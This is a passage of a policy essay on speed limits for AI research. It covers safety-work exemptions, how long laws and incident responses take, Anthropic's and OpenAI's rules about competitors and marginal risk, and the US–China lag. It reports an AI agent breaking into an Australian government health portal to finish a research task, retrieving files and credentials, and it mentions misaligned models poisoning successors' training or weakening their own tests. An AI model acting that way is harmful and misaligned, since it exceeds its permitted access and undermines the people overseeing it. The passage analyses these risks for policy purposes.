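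Both versions depend on what the research is for, and a company can describe almost any project as safety work. A rule based on results would be harder to get around. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that made their models significantly less capable. A company could use the same tests to identify methods that make models significantly more capable, and keep those methods from its capability teams until the wait is over. Some useful knowledge could still reach those teams, since a safety team may learn something that no benchmark measures, and its members talk to their colleagues.

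A short wait can help even without a perfect separation between safety and capability work. If 20 percent of the exempt work also benefits capabilities, the rule still steers most of the new model's early work towards safety. The larger danger is that the exemption gradually expands until most research qualifies. The company could prevent this by publishing a short list of exempt projects before it finishes training the model and letting outside evaluators inspect the logs. The evaluators would need good access, though, and thezvi says AI companies aren't yet giving their embedded evaluators everything that "employee-like access" implied, partly to protect intellectual property.

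### Evidence that would justify a higher limit

A company that wants a higher speed limit should show that it now fixes real safety problems faster. A simple measure is the time between the discovery of a failure in one of its main models and a fix that outsiders have confirmed. If that took 20 weeks before automation and takes 8 weeks now, safety work on that kind of problem has become 2.5 times as fast. The fix should still work after the rest of the model's training, and the failures measured should include some that had no benchmark when they appeared. Otherwise the company would measure only the work that is easiest to automate.

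The measurement should also cover security and the writing and review of safety cases. The limit should rise only as far as the slowest necessary part allows. If alignment fixes are 2.5 times as fast but outside reviews take as long as before, the company hasn't shown that it can safely release new models 2.5 times as often. If safety work was already behind, the company should use the extra speed to catch up before it raises the limit.

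By this standard, the results of 2026 don't yet justify moving a threshold, because they don't show how much faster a whole company gets from an unfamiliar problem to a reliable safeguard. They do show that AI can do some safety research quickly and cheaply, which is a good reason to give such research far more computing power.

Promised safety gains should not count. Suppose capability and safety readiness both advance two units a year, with readiness one unit ahead, and a company speeds capability up to three units a year because it expects automation to do the same for safety. If the safety gains arrive a year late, the lead is gone. If the company waits a year to see the gains first, it gives up one unit of capability progress, which it can make later. Anthropic's research threshold already counts acceleration that Anthropic only expects, but it makes sense to be stricter about safety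 gains, because overestimating them is much more dangerous than underestimating them.

A higher limit based on verified gains should also lapse with each new generation of models unless the company can show that its automated safety work still succeeds on the new model. A method that works on one generation may fail on the next, as happened with the April result when Anthropic moved from small models to production.

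## Is fast progress dangerous even if safety keeps pace?

Suppose a company could prove that automation had sped up its alignment and security work exactly as much as its capability work. It could then double its research speed without losing any of its technical safety lead. The company would cross a threshold based on absolute speed but not one based on speed relative to safety readiness, so the choice between the two depends on what danger, if any, remains.

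*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) considers what would happen if AI compressed a century of technological progress into a decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) considers a similar acceleration in AI research itself. Its co-authors include Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. The paper estimates that once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if returns to research stay near past estimates and nothing else slows it down. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

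Both papers describe accelerations much larger than the doubling in Anthropic's policy. MacAskill and Moorhouse also say they are arguing only that people would struggle to make good decisions quickly enough, not that faster progress is worse.

### Responses that take calendar time

Faster technological progress can change the course of history if people and institutions don't speed up with it. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the past century's inventions while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. At ten times the speed, the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 would have lasted 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that he believed the government would have taken a much riskier course if it had had to decide within 24 hours.

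At double speed the crisis would still have lasted six and a half days, so the example says little about a doubling. A small calculation is more useful. Divide the response to a new danger into technical work, which takes a time *a* at the normal speed of research, and everything that doesn't speed up, such as a public consultation, which takes a time *c*. If capability research and technical safety work both run at *v* times their normal speed, the response takes *a* ÷ *v* + *c*. In that time capability advances by

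*v* × (*a* ÷ *v* + *c*) = *a* + *v* × *c*

The technical work in a response speeds up along with capability, so capabilities advance by the same amount during that work however fast research goes. Other steps take a fixed amount of calendar time, so capabilities advance further during them when research is faster. For example, suppose a response takes six months of technical work at normal speed, followed by three months of fixed calendar time. At normal speed, capabilities advance by nine months' worth of progress before the response is ready. If all research went ten times faster, capabilities would still advance by six months' worth of normal progress during the technical work, but by 30 months' worth during the fixed steps, for a total of 36.

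| Research speed | Length of the response | Normal progress made meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9 months | 9 months |
| 2 times | 6 months | 12 months |
| 5 times | 4.2 months | 21 months |
| 10 times | 3.6 months | 36 months |

A company with a lead of twelve months' normal progress could respond in time at double speed, but no faster. In general, the limit is

*v* ≤ (*L* − *a*) ÷ *c*

where *L* is the safety lead. The earlier limit of *L* ÷ *τ* treated the whole repair as calendar time. Here only *c* limits the speed, and if *c* were zero, a company with a large enough lead could go as fast as it liked.

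Chan and colleagues expect the part of safety work that takes calendar time to vary with the kind of danger. In cybersecurity, attacks and defences might both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. Physical security also takes time, because people have to build secure facilities and vet the staff.

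Public deliberation may be the hardest part to speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties can take years to negotiate, officials need time to learn about a subject, and terms of office usually last for years. If research ran at double speed throughout a four-year term, voters would get one chance to replace their leaders for every eight years' worth of progress. At ten times the speed, they would get one for every forty years' worth.

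### How long laws take

The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The duties for high-risk systems, such as those employers use to choose staff, were due to take effect in August 2026. A later amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

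New York was quicker with its RAISE Act, which sets safety duties for developers of the most capable models. Lawmakers introduced the bill in March 2025 and the governor signed it that December. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Suppose AI capability, measured by the length of task a model can complete, doubles every four months, or every two months if progress is twice as fast.

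| Stage of the law | Months | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at two months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, signature to effect | 12 | 3 | 6 |
| RAISE Act, introduction to effect | 22 | 5.5 | 11 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 10 | 20 |
| EU AI Act, proposal to first high-risk duties | 79 | 20 | 40 |

The longest rows are not forecasts, since twenty doublings would be a millionfold increase and nobody knows whether a trend can last that long. But even the quickest row includes three doublings at the slower pace, so a legislature that starts work when a danger appears will probably finish too late.

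Lawmakers choose some of this delay. More than half of the RAISE Act's 22 months come after the signature, partly to give companies time to comply. The EU took only about eight months to pass the amendment that postponed its own rules, though a postponement is easier to agree on than a new duty.

Legislators can also act before they know whether a danger will appear. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence comes in. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. If an agency already has the power to stop a training run once that sign appears, it could respond within days. Delays in lawmaking would then matter mostly for dangers that existing law doesn't cover.

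### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental internal model to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the Australian state of Victoria. The model had trouble finding the answer and broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website run by the government agency Services Australia (IT-Online, *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches*, 2026). It ran commands and retrieved internal files, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed anyone's medical records.

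Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the breach happened on 18 June and complained that OpenAI had not notified Services Australia until 10 September, 84 days later, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*. If the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every four months, they could handle tasks about 1.6 times as long by the end of that delay, or about 2.6 times as long if it doubles every two months.

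Documents that the Australian government released in November show what happened during the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses Australian time, which puts the breach early on 19 June and makes the delay 83 days.

| Stage | Days | Doublings at four months each | Doublings at two months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach until OpenAI had recorded it internally | Up to 54 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
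| Internal record until OpenAI's email | At least 29 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Email until the Prime Minister's office knew | 9 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| **Total** | **92** | **0.76** | **1.51** |

OpenAI had sent its email to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, where Services Australia's security staff found it almost 36 hours later. The email also understated the breach. In it, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but its statement of 28 September, as reproduced by IT-Online, lists credentials among what the model retrieved. Australians therefore waited more than three months for a fuller account.

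Almost all of this delay was avoidable. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently, which could cut the 54 days to minutes. The next 29 days passed after the company had written the incident down, and it could have sent an email sooner without any new technology. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for its handling of the response.

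The breach is therefore good evidence that organisations take much longer to respond than they have to, though only weak evidence that some responses can't go faster. It also shows that technical safety work can improve without anyone outside the company hearing about a problem sooner. Australia might have detected the breach itself, but its systems missed it too, and Albanese promised to investigate why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government now expects to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

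### Errors that reach the next generation

When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the Medicare breach had gone unnoticed for about three weeks. OpenAI found it only because the later attack prompted a review of billions of earlier training and evaluation runs. If someone had caught the breach in June, the company could have tightened its network controls before July.

Discovering a flaw late is worse when the flawed model has helped to build its successors. Chan and colleagues warn that a misaligned system could "poison" the development of the next one. The misaligned system might, for example, write biased training data or weaken the tests for its own flaw. Retraining it would then not be enough, because the company would also have to find everything the first model had contributed to later ones.

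The chance of catching an error in time depends on how long a generation lasts. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) defines "generation time" as the time to complete one feedback loop and argues that it is a pivotal but neglected factor in how an intelligence explosion would unfold. Suppose a flaw stays hidden for 54 days, as the Medicare breach may have. If a generation takes 20 weeks, the company discovers the flaw before finishing the next model, but if it takes four weeks, as at OpenAI's fivefold speed, the company has built almost two more generations by then.

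Faster safety work can solve part of this. If automated monitoring finds the flaw five times as fast, in about 11 days, the company is no worse off than before. But some flaws appear only after months of use, or when an outside victim complains. A fixed waiting period gives those flaws time to emerge. The 60-day wait that Amodei wants in law would have covered the 54 days, but Anthropic's own 14-day wait would not have.

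Chan and colleagues also worry that as people do less of the research, they will lose the expertise to recognise problems. This is a serious danger, but it comes from automation more than speed. A laboratory that handed all its research to AI but worked slowly would lose the same expertise, so a speed limit alone wouldn't prevent the loss.

### When one developer pulls far ahead

Even with perfect alignment and security, somebody could still use AI to take power. An AI system that reliably obeys its owner is safer in most respects, but it is also a better tool for an owner with bad intentions.

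MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators currently depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but that loyal AI systems could replace them. They think people using such systems could seize power before misaligned AI does, because a takeover by AI would be easier with help from people who already have some power. Chan and colleagues argue that existing checks on companies and governments work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others".

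Speed matters because it turns a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. At normal speed, that gap is four months of progress. If everyone moves five times as fast and open models still trail by four months, the gap grows to 20 months of normal progress.

The gap can grow even faster if progress compounds. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example of two economies that follow the same growth curve, with the leader one unit of time ahead. Under steady exponential growth, with each economy growing by a factor of e (about 2.7) per unit of time, the leader always remains 2.7 times as large. But suppose growth itself accelerates, so that the follower's size at time *t* is e to the power *t*². The leader's size is then e to the power (*t* + 1)², and the ratio between them is

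e^((*t* + 1)² − *t*²) = e^(2*t* + 1)

The leader starts 2.7 times as large as its rival, is 20 times as large after one unit of time, and is almost 150 times as large after two. It can gain this advantage without cheating or working harder.

Nobody has yet held a lead like this in AI, so the argument relies on models and historical comparisons. Chan and colleagues accept that the spread of technology could preserve checks on power, and that gains in fields where defence has the advantage could make the world more stable. Rivals could also react before the gap became decisive, but Chan and colleagues worry that they might do so by threatening or attacking the country that is pulling ahead. Fast progress could therefore cause a war even if the leader had no plans to use its advantage.

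A speed limit would keep the gap smaller if it applied to every leading developer. It would widen the gap if a government exempted a company it favoured, which Chan and colleagues mention as a possible abuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that a group of countries with a large lead could use it to slow down during the most dangerous period. Those countries would then have the concentrated power that other countries fear, so they would have to credibly promise to share it.

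That kind of agreement is easier to reach early. A country with a 20 percent chance of winning everything might prefer a guaranteed 20 percent share, but a country that knows it will win no longer has that reason to share. Fast progress leaves less time to negotiate before the winner is clear.

### Whether AI can speed up institutions

AI could also make governments faster by summarising evidence, drafting rules, predicting the effects of a policy or helping rival countries find an acceptable agreement. In the Medicare case, an AI system could have read the email when it arrived at 2:42 a.m. and woken someone who could act on it.

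MacAskill and Moorhouse say civil servants who work on sensitive matters in Britain and the United States can't easily use the best publicly available AI models. Better procurement rules and training would help. Chan and colleagues recommend introducing AI safely into government and writing emergency plans beforehand. If these measures halved the calendar part of the earlier response, from twelve weeks to six, the safe speed would rise from two to four times normal.

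But faster drafting doesn't shorten every step. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of Pfizer's Covid vaccine. American advisers met to consider the emergency application almost a month after the company announced its trial results. One possible reason was a rule requiring at least 15 days' notice of such meetings. Congress could shorten the notice, but outsiders would then have less time to prepare objections. Shortening court hearings and consultations would cause the same problem, because they are slow partly so that people outside government can take part.

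Leaders who rely on AI advice also have to decide whether to believe it. Two systems might give conflicting recommendations, or one might produce a 300-page analysis that no minister has time to read. Institutions can become much faster, but if research runs ten times as fast, they probably can't speed up as much unless people give up a large share of the decisions.

### What slowing down costs

A speed limit also delays the benefits of AI, including new medicines. Suppose a limit delays medical progress by a year and a million people die as a result. If the limit guards against a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it saves more lives than are lost to the delay when it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by more than one in 8,000. If the catastrophe would kill ten million people, the limit has to lower the chance by more than one in ten.

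These numbers are invented and leave out future generations, but they show why people who agree about research speed can still disagree about a limit. They may have different worst cases in mind, or they may disagree about whether a delay reduces the risk at all, since a year in which governments do nothing adds very little safety.

A careful developer might also lose its lead because of the delay. MacAskill and Moorhouse think regulation would probably need international agreement to work, because it could otherwise favour countries that ignored it. They also suggest starting the acceleration earlier and spreading it out, instead of slowing down now. If companies find the easy software improvements sooner, there is less room for a sudden jump later, when they have more chips. On this argument, a limit that holds back software while data centres keep growing could make the eventual acceleration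 steeper.

This is a good reason not to freeze software research for years and then remove all restrictions at once. It is a weaker reason to let a company double its speed today, because nobody knows how much room for improvement will be left, and if there is plenty, starting early only makes the fastest period come sooner.

### Whether readiness already includes slow institutions

A supporter of relative rules can reply that safety readiness already covers these dangers, because it includes governance. If legislatures can cope only with today's systems, then safety hasn't kept pace with more capable ones, however good the alignment work is.

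The reply is correct about calendar delays, but including governance in readiness isn't enough if the rule is based only on the ratio of speeds or the size of the lead. Neither rule shortens the part of a response that takes calendar time or slows research to allow for it. The rule has to set a minimum lead in months that includes the time people take to notice an error.

Concentrated power is harder to include in a measure of readiness, because readiness is a level of capability, and the same model might be harmless when five competing companies have it and dangerous when only one does. To cover this risk, a rule would also have to limit how far one developer may get ahead of the others. That limit is still relative, but it compares developers with each other rather than capabilities with safeguards.

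A broad enough definition turns the absolute view into a relative one. Speed is dangerous because something else is slower, whether that is a legislature, an investigation or a rival. But the slowest institutions change so little from year to year that a rule based on them would act much like a fixed speed limit. Chan and colleagues ask policymakers to consider both kinds of rule, one requiring adequate safety measures and one limiting how much capabilities may rise in a given period.

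A sensible policy would therefore base a maximum speed for AI research on measured response times and raise that limit only when those times fall. Better alignment work alone would not justify raising it.

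## Whose readiness should count: one developer's or everyone's?

A speed limit based on response times depends on whose response times it counts. A company might contain a problem with its new model in days, while hospitals vulnerable to attacks using that model might need a year to replace their old software.

Suppose a company has trained a model at level 5 on some scale of capability. The numbers here are invented.

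| Whose readiness | Highest level they can handle | Lead over a level 5 model |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | 6 | +1 |
| Its closest rival | 4 | −1 |
| The government | 3 | −2 |
| Hospitals and power companies | 2 | −3 |

If only the developer's readiness counts, the company has a level to spare. If everyone's counts, it should have stopped three levels ago.

Whose readiness should count depends on the danger. If a model might sabotage its own training, the developer's readiness matters most, because nobody else can do much about it. If criminals might use the model to attack hospitals, the developer's filters can protect the hospitals only until someone offers a similar model without filters. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose filters anyone can remove, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If hospitals need ten months to secure their software, the developer's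 filters protect them for about the first four months and leave them exposed for the other six.

Even a company's own readiness depends partly on others. Anthropic bases the security it recommends on the strongest plausible attackers outside a credible industry-wide safety regime. Developers inside the regime wouldn't have to treat each other as threats to their models' weights. If a dangerous rival joined, a company's existing security would be adequate for more capable models.

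### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, and to hold back if it lacked the safeguards, whatever its competitors did. Anthropic dropped that unilateral promise in version 3.0, arguing that society should care about the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, it said, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the industry.

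The old policy was also meant to influence others. When a model crossed a dangerous threshold, Anthropic would add safeguards and use its evidence to persuade companies and governments to do the same. In practice, Anthropic often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold or only come close. It added the safeguards anyway, but it couldn't make a strong case for others to act when it was uncertain itself. It had managed its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons at a reasonable cost, but thought the next levels of protection might be impossible for one company to reach. It decided against defining those levels so that they were easy to meet, because that would defeat their purpose.

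The case against the change is a good one. Anthropic admitted that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it dropped the promise before finding out how hard it would be to keep. And a company that will stop only when its rivals do gives them no reason to stop first. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

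Anthropic replies that a careful company at the frontier makes the others more careful, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones, and some companies later added similar filters against biological weapons. Amodei says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. But thezvi objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this strategy also draws others into a race to superintelligence, and that even Anthropic's standards are far too low.

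The evidence for a race to the top is somewhat awkward for Anthropic, because the other companies copied its policy while it still contained the unilateral promise. But they mostly copied the practices of writing policies and building filters, which burden a company much less than a long pause would, and nobody has shown that rivals would copy a pause.

Anthropic hasn't ruled out pausing alone. Since April, its policy has said that it may pause even when none of its formal commitments requires it. The current text says it "would strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but leaves the decision to the company. The argument against pausing alone is much weaker for a short pause than for a long one, as Anthropic's six-week delay to its next model suggests.

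### Three promises about competitors

Anthropic replaces the old promise with three narrower ones in Appendix A of version 3.4. The first two rows below concern "highly capable" models, meaning those past its threshold for automated research.

| Situation | What Anthropic must have evidence of | What it promises | Will it delay its work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
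| Competitors are careful | Every competitor that has such a model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it has caught up with them |
| A competitor has a better safeguard | The safeguard is significantly better and would cost Anthropic about the same or less | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

When Anthropic leads, its promise to delay until safeguards are ready lasts only while its lead is significant. Suppose it is four months ahead and considers any lead over two months significant. The promise would then lapse after a two-month delay. If Anthropic needs protection against theft by states, and that takes 18 months to build, it will be free to continue long before the protection is ready.

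Anthropic has to match its competitors' caution only when all of them are careful, so a single careless competitor releases it from the promise. If four competitors each have a 70 percent chance of having a strong safety argument, and those chances are independent, the chance that all four have one is about 24 percent (0.7⁴).

The promise about better safeguards is the easiest to apply, since it doesn't depend on who is ahead or how every other company behaves. It is also the least demanding, because Anthropic can continue while it tries to catch up.

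No row covers several companies running close together with at least one of them careless. That is the situation Anthropic described when it changed the policy, and probably the most likely one. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which row applies. Since each promise requires clear or strong evidence, the company usually has no firm obligation when it is uncertain. It would be safer to require Anthropic to act as the leader until it has evidence that a rival is close. Evaluators working inside several companies could supply that evidence without revealing how anyone's model works.

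### How marginal risk adds up

A company can also justify going ahead by pointing to marginal risk, the risk it adds given the risk that others' systems already pose. Anthropic allows this argument but attaches conditions. It has to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to what others are doing. If it relies on marginal risk when the industry's total risk is high, its report must also cover four things:

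- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits come from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

If the argument plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust both have to approve the report explicitly.

OpenAI has a marginal-risk clause too. If a rival releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

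These conditions rule out the crudest excuses, but marginal reasoning can still go wrong even when everyone is honest. Suppose three firms can each release a model that would help criminals attack hospitals, and none has adequate safeguards. A criminal who already has one such model gains little from another, so each release adds less risk than the one before.

| Firms that release | Chance of a catastrophe that year | Added by the last release |
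|---|---|---|
| None | 0 percent | – |
| One | 10 percent | 10 points |
| Two | 13 percent | 3 points |
| Three | 15 percent | 2 points |

Each firm will accept up to three percentage points of added risk in return for the benefits of its model. If each expects the other two to release their models, it calculates that its own release would add only two points. All three go ahead, and the chance of a catastrophe is 15 percent. Their reports together account for six of those points, so no firm has counted the other nine.

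If each firm instead expected the others to hold back, each would calculate that releasing would add ten points of risk, and none would release. So the same firms applying the same rule could end up with a risk of 0 or 15 percent, depending on what they expect of each other. Anthropic defines marginal risk by comparison with the risks "unavoidably" posed by other systems. The three firms in this example could avoid all of the risk by acting together, even though none of them can avoid the risk from the other two alone.

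OpenAI's clause is better in one respect. It requires a rival to have released something first, so a mistaken forecast about a competitor wouldn't be enough to invoke it. But once one firm releases, the second would add only three points and the third only two, and either might call its increase too small to matter. The clause also requires a firm to stay more protective than the rival, which is a weak condition if the rival has almost no protection.

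Total risk can also rise from one generation of models to the next. Once all three firms have released their models, they judge their next ones against an existing risk of 15 percent. If each new model adds one percentage point and each firm releases two a year, total risk rises by six points a year, although no report shows an increase of more than one point.

Anthropic's requirement to admit high absolute risk would help the public notice this, but it doesn't set a level of total risk beyond which the company must stop. A limit on the industry's total risk would do that, if anyone could estimate the total well enough and had the power to enforce the limit.

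Marginal reasoning is sometimes sound. Suppose two careless firms have already released their models, so the risk is 13 percent. A third firm's model adds two points, but its safety research lets the other two fix flaws that account for four points. The total falls to 11 percent, and the third firm was right to go ahead. Anthropic hopes to have this effect. Every company can make the same claim, though, so the claim should count only when a company can name the safeguard and show that its rivals are using it.

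### How soon others catch up

A company that pauses alone creates danger only if a less careful developer can overtake it. In November, Amodei wrote that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over Chinese models is rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Other estimates of China's lag are similar. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* (2026) reports that a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more".

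A slowdown can't gain more time than the length of these gaps. Suppose American companies are nine months ahead and slow to half speed while Chinese companies keep their old pace. The lead lasts 18 months, during which the Americans make nine months' worth of progress, so they end up nine months behind where they would have been at full speed. At three quarters of normal speed, the lead lasts three years, but the delay by the end is still nine months.

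*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei accepts this limit. But he hopes to gain an extra year or two, and by his own estimate the American lead is rarely more than a year. If China keeps its pace, an American slowdown can gain a year at best.

But Chinese companies may not be able to keep their pace, because part of it comes from following the leaders. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares them to a cyclist riding in a slipstream. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), use methods that American companies have already proven, and buy training data months later at a much lower price. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by about seven months on average, judged by public release dates. ChinaTalk thinks the true gap is about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models to themselves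 for a while.

The think tank IFP estimates that without distillation, the top American companies would lead the Chinese ones by about 13 months because they have about 16 times as much computing power. Distillation cuts that lead roughly in half. On these figures, if American progress stopped completely, Chinese companies might pull ahead in about seven months at their present speed, or later if they slowed down without new American models to copy. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could probably slow down without an agreement and still stay ahead. This is plausible, but the evidence on distillation is thin, and even a 13-month lead is much shorter than two years.

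ChinaTalk adds that holding finished models back from the public would probably preserve the American lead, since Chinese companies would have less to copy. But it wouldn't slow AI research inside the American companies, which could still use the models.

Amodei also wants democracies to make their lead "as large as possible", with stricter controls on chips and distillation, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. A larger lead would allow a longer slowdown, but Bauschard worries that such a lead could also provoke a conflict, because China's leaders might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI before the advantage became permanent.

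A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, described in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, models the race as a game between a leader and a follower. The outcome depends on the gap between them, how much the winner gains, how bad losing control would be, and how sure they are that the prize exists. There are four possible results:

- both pause
- both race
- both would prefer to pause, but each fears that the other will cheat
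- the leader pauses and the follower sprints to overtake it.

According to The New Indian Express, Amodei's plan assumes the last of these and tries to stop the follower by restricting its chips. In the model, the follower stops sprinting when it comes to believe a catastrophe would be worse for it, not when it has fewer chips. If that is right, sharing evidence about accidents with China could do more to bring about a slowdown than export controls. It is also unclear how hard China would sprint, since Chan says Chinese policymakers are mainly trying to spread AI through industry and public services, not to build human-level AI.

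### Agreements between companies

In the second step of Amodei's September plan, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". This would include both a readiness standard and a speed limit, though he hasn't put a number on the limit. For the readiness standard, NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* describes safeguard checkpoints based on evidence of particular safety properties.

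Competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law, which forbids many agreements to restrict competition. Amodei thinks governments may have to grant limited exemptions. Lawyers have begun to offer advice on the problem, including Seul, Kully and Serafino (2026) in *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts*, published in November. A shared safety standard would probably be easier to defend than a shared speed limit, because companies could still compete to meet the standard first.

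The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that such an arrangement would protect the established companies from newcomers. It also questions whether the people checking compliance would be independent, since Anthropic is paying one of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. If companies agree on a standard, it would be better for a common fund or a government to pay the evaluators.

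Amodei prefers regulating all the leading American companies, because regulation also covers those unwilling to cooperate. In the three-firm example, a law would work mainly by changing what the firms expect of each other. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, objects that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

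The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September, sets no standard for speed or readiness. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). An auditor can check whether a company follows its own rules, but without a common standard, two companies with very different safeguards could both pass.

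### Agreements with China

Amodei's third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, at four levels of ambition. The lowest level is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, which sets no speed limit or general standard of readiness. The third level is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the highest is a full pause.

Amodei compares the speed limit to SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. But The New Indian Express points out that satellites can count missiles, while a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. It cites the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them.

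A readiness standard would be as hard to verify from outside as a speed standard, since satellites can't show a company's monitoring or its rate of progress. Both kinds of agreement would need inspectors inside the companies. Inspectors could test a particular safeguard during a visit, but they would need records over many months to measure a rate of progress.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems eager for a slowdown. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Kumari (2026) in *AI slow down*. The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance, as quoted by Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

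In September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Neither sets a standard for speed or readiness, but the channel could improve readiness. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, and a channel that people used could cut that kind of delay to hours.

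| Measure | Speed limit | Readiness standard |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's second step | Yes, without a number | Yes, but not yet written |
| Third step: ban on AI-assisted biological weapons | No | No |
| Third step: limit on self-improving AI | Yes | No |
| Third step: full pause | Yes, at zero | No |
| White House accord | No | No |
| US–China dialogue | No | No |

### A promise that starts when everyone signs

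Companies could also make a promise that takes effect only once a named list of competitors has signed it. No company would have to stop alone, which answers Anthropic's objection to its old policy. Each could sign early at little risk, and anyone could see which companies had not signed.

Such a promise would show whether fear of competitors is the real obstacle. thezvi wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone, and suspects he wouldn't. A company might refuse because it thinks the benefits of AI are worth the risk even without a race. That view is legitimate, but it isn't the reason Anthropic gave for dropping its pledge.

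In the three-firm example, the promise would be fairly stable once all three had signed. A firm that broke it alone would add ten points of risk, far more than the three points it considers acceptable, so it could no longer use marginal risk as an excuse. The signatories would need evaluators to tell them quickly if someone cheated. They would also need every developer close to the frontier to sign, because a fourth firm four months behind could release its model before they had finished their safeguards.

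## What changed when Anthropic met its doubling threshold

Anthropic met its doubling threshold in November 2026 with no such agreement in force, so it had to decide on its own what to do next. It disclosed the result in an amended prospectus for its public share offering. By then METR had been questioning the company's account of its research speed for six months.

### How the estimates approached two

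In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in May and decided that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and pointed out that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

The next risk report came out in August and covered models up to 15 July. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version in which Anthropic was less confident. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. It thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also considered a figure above two plausible.

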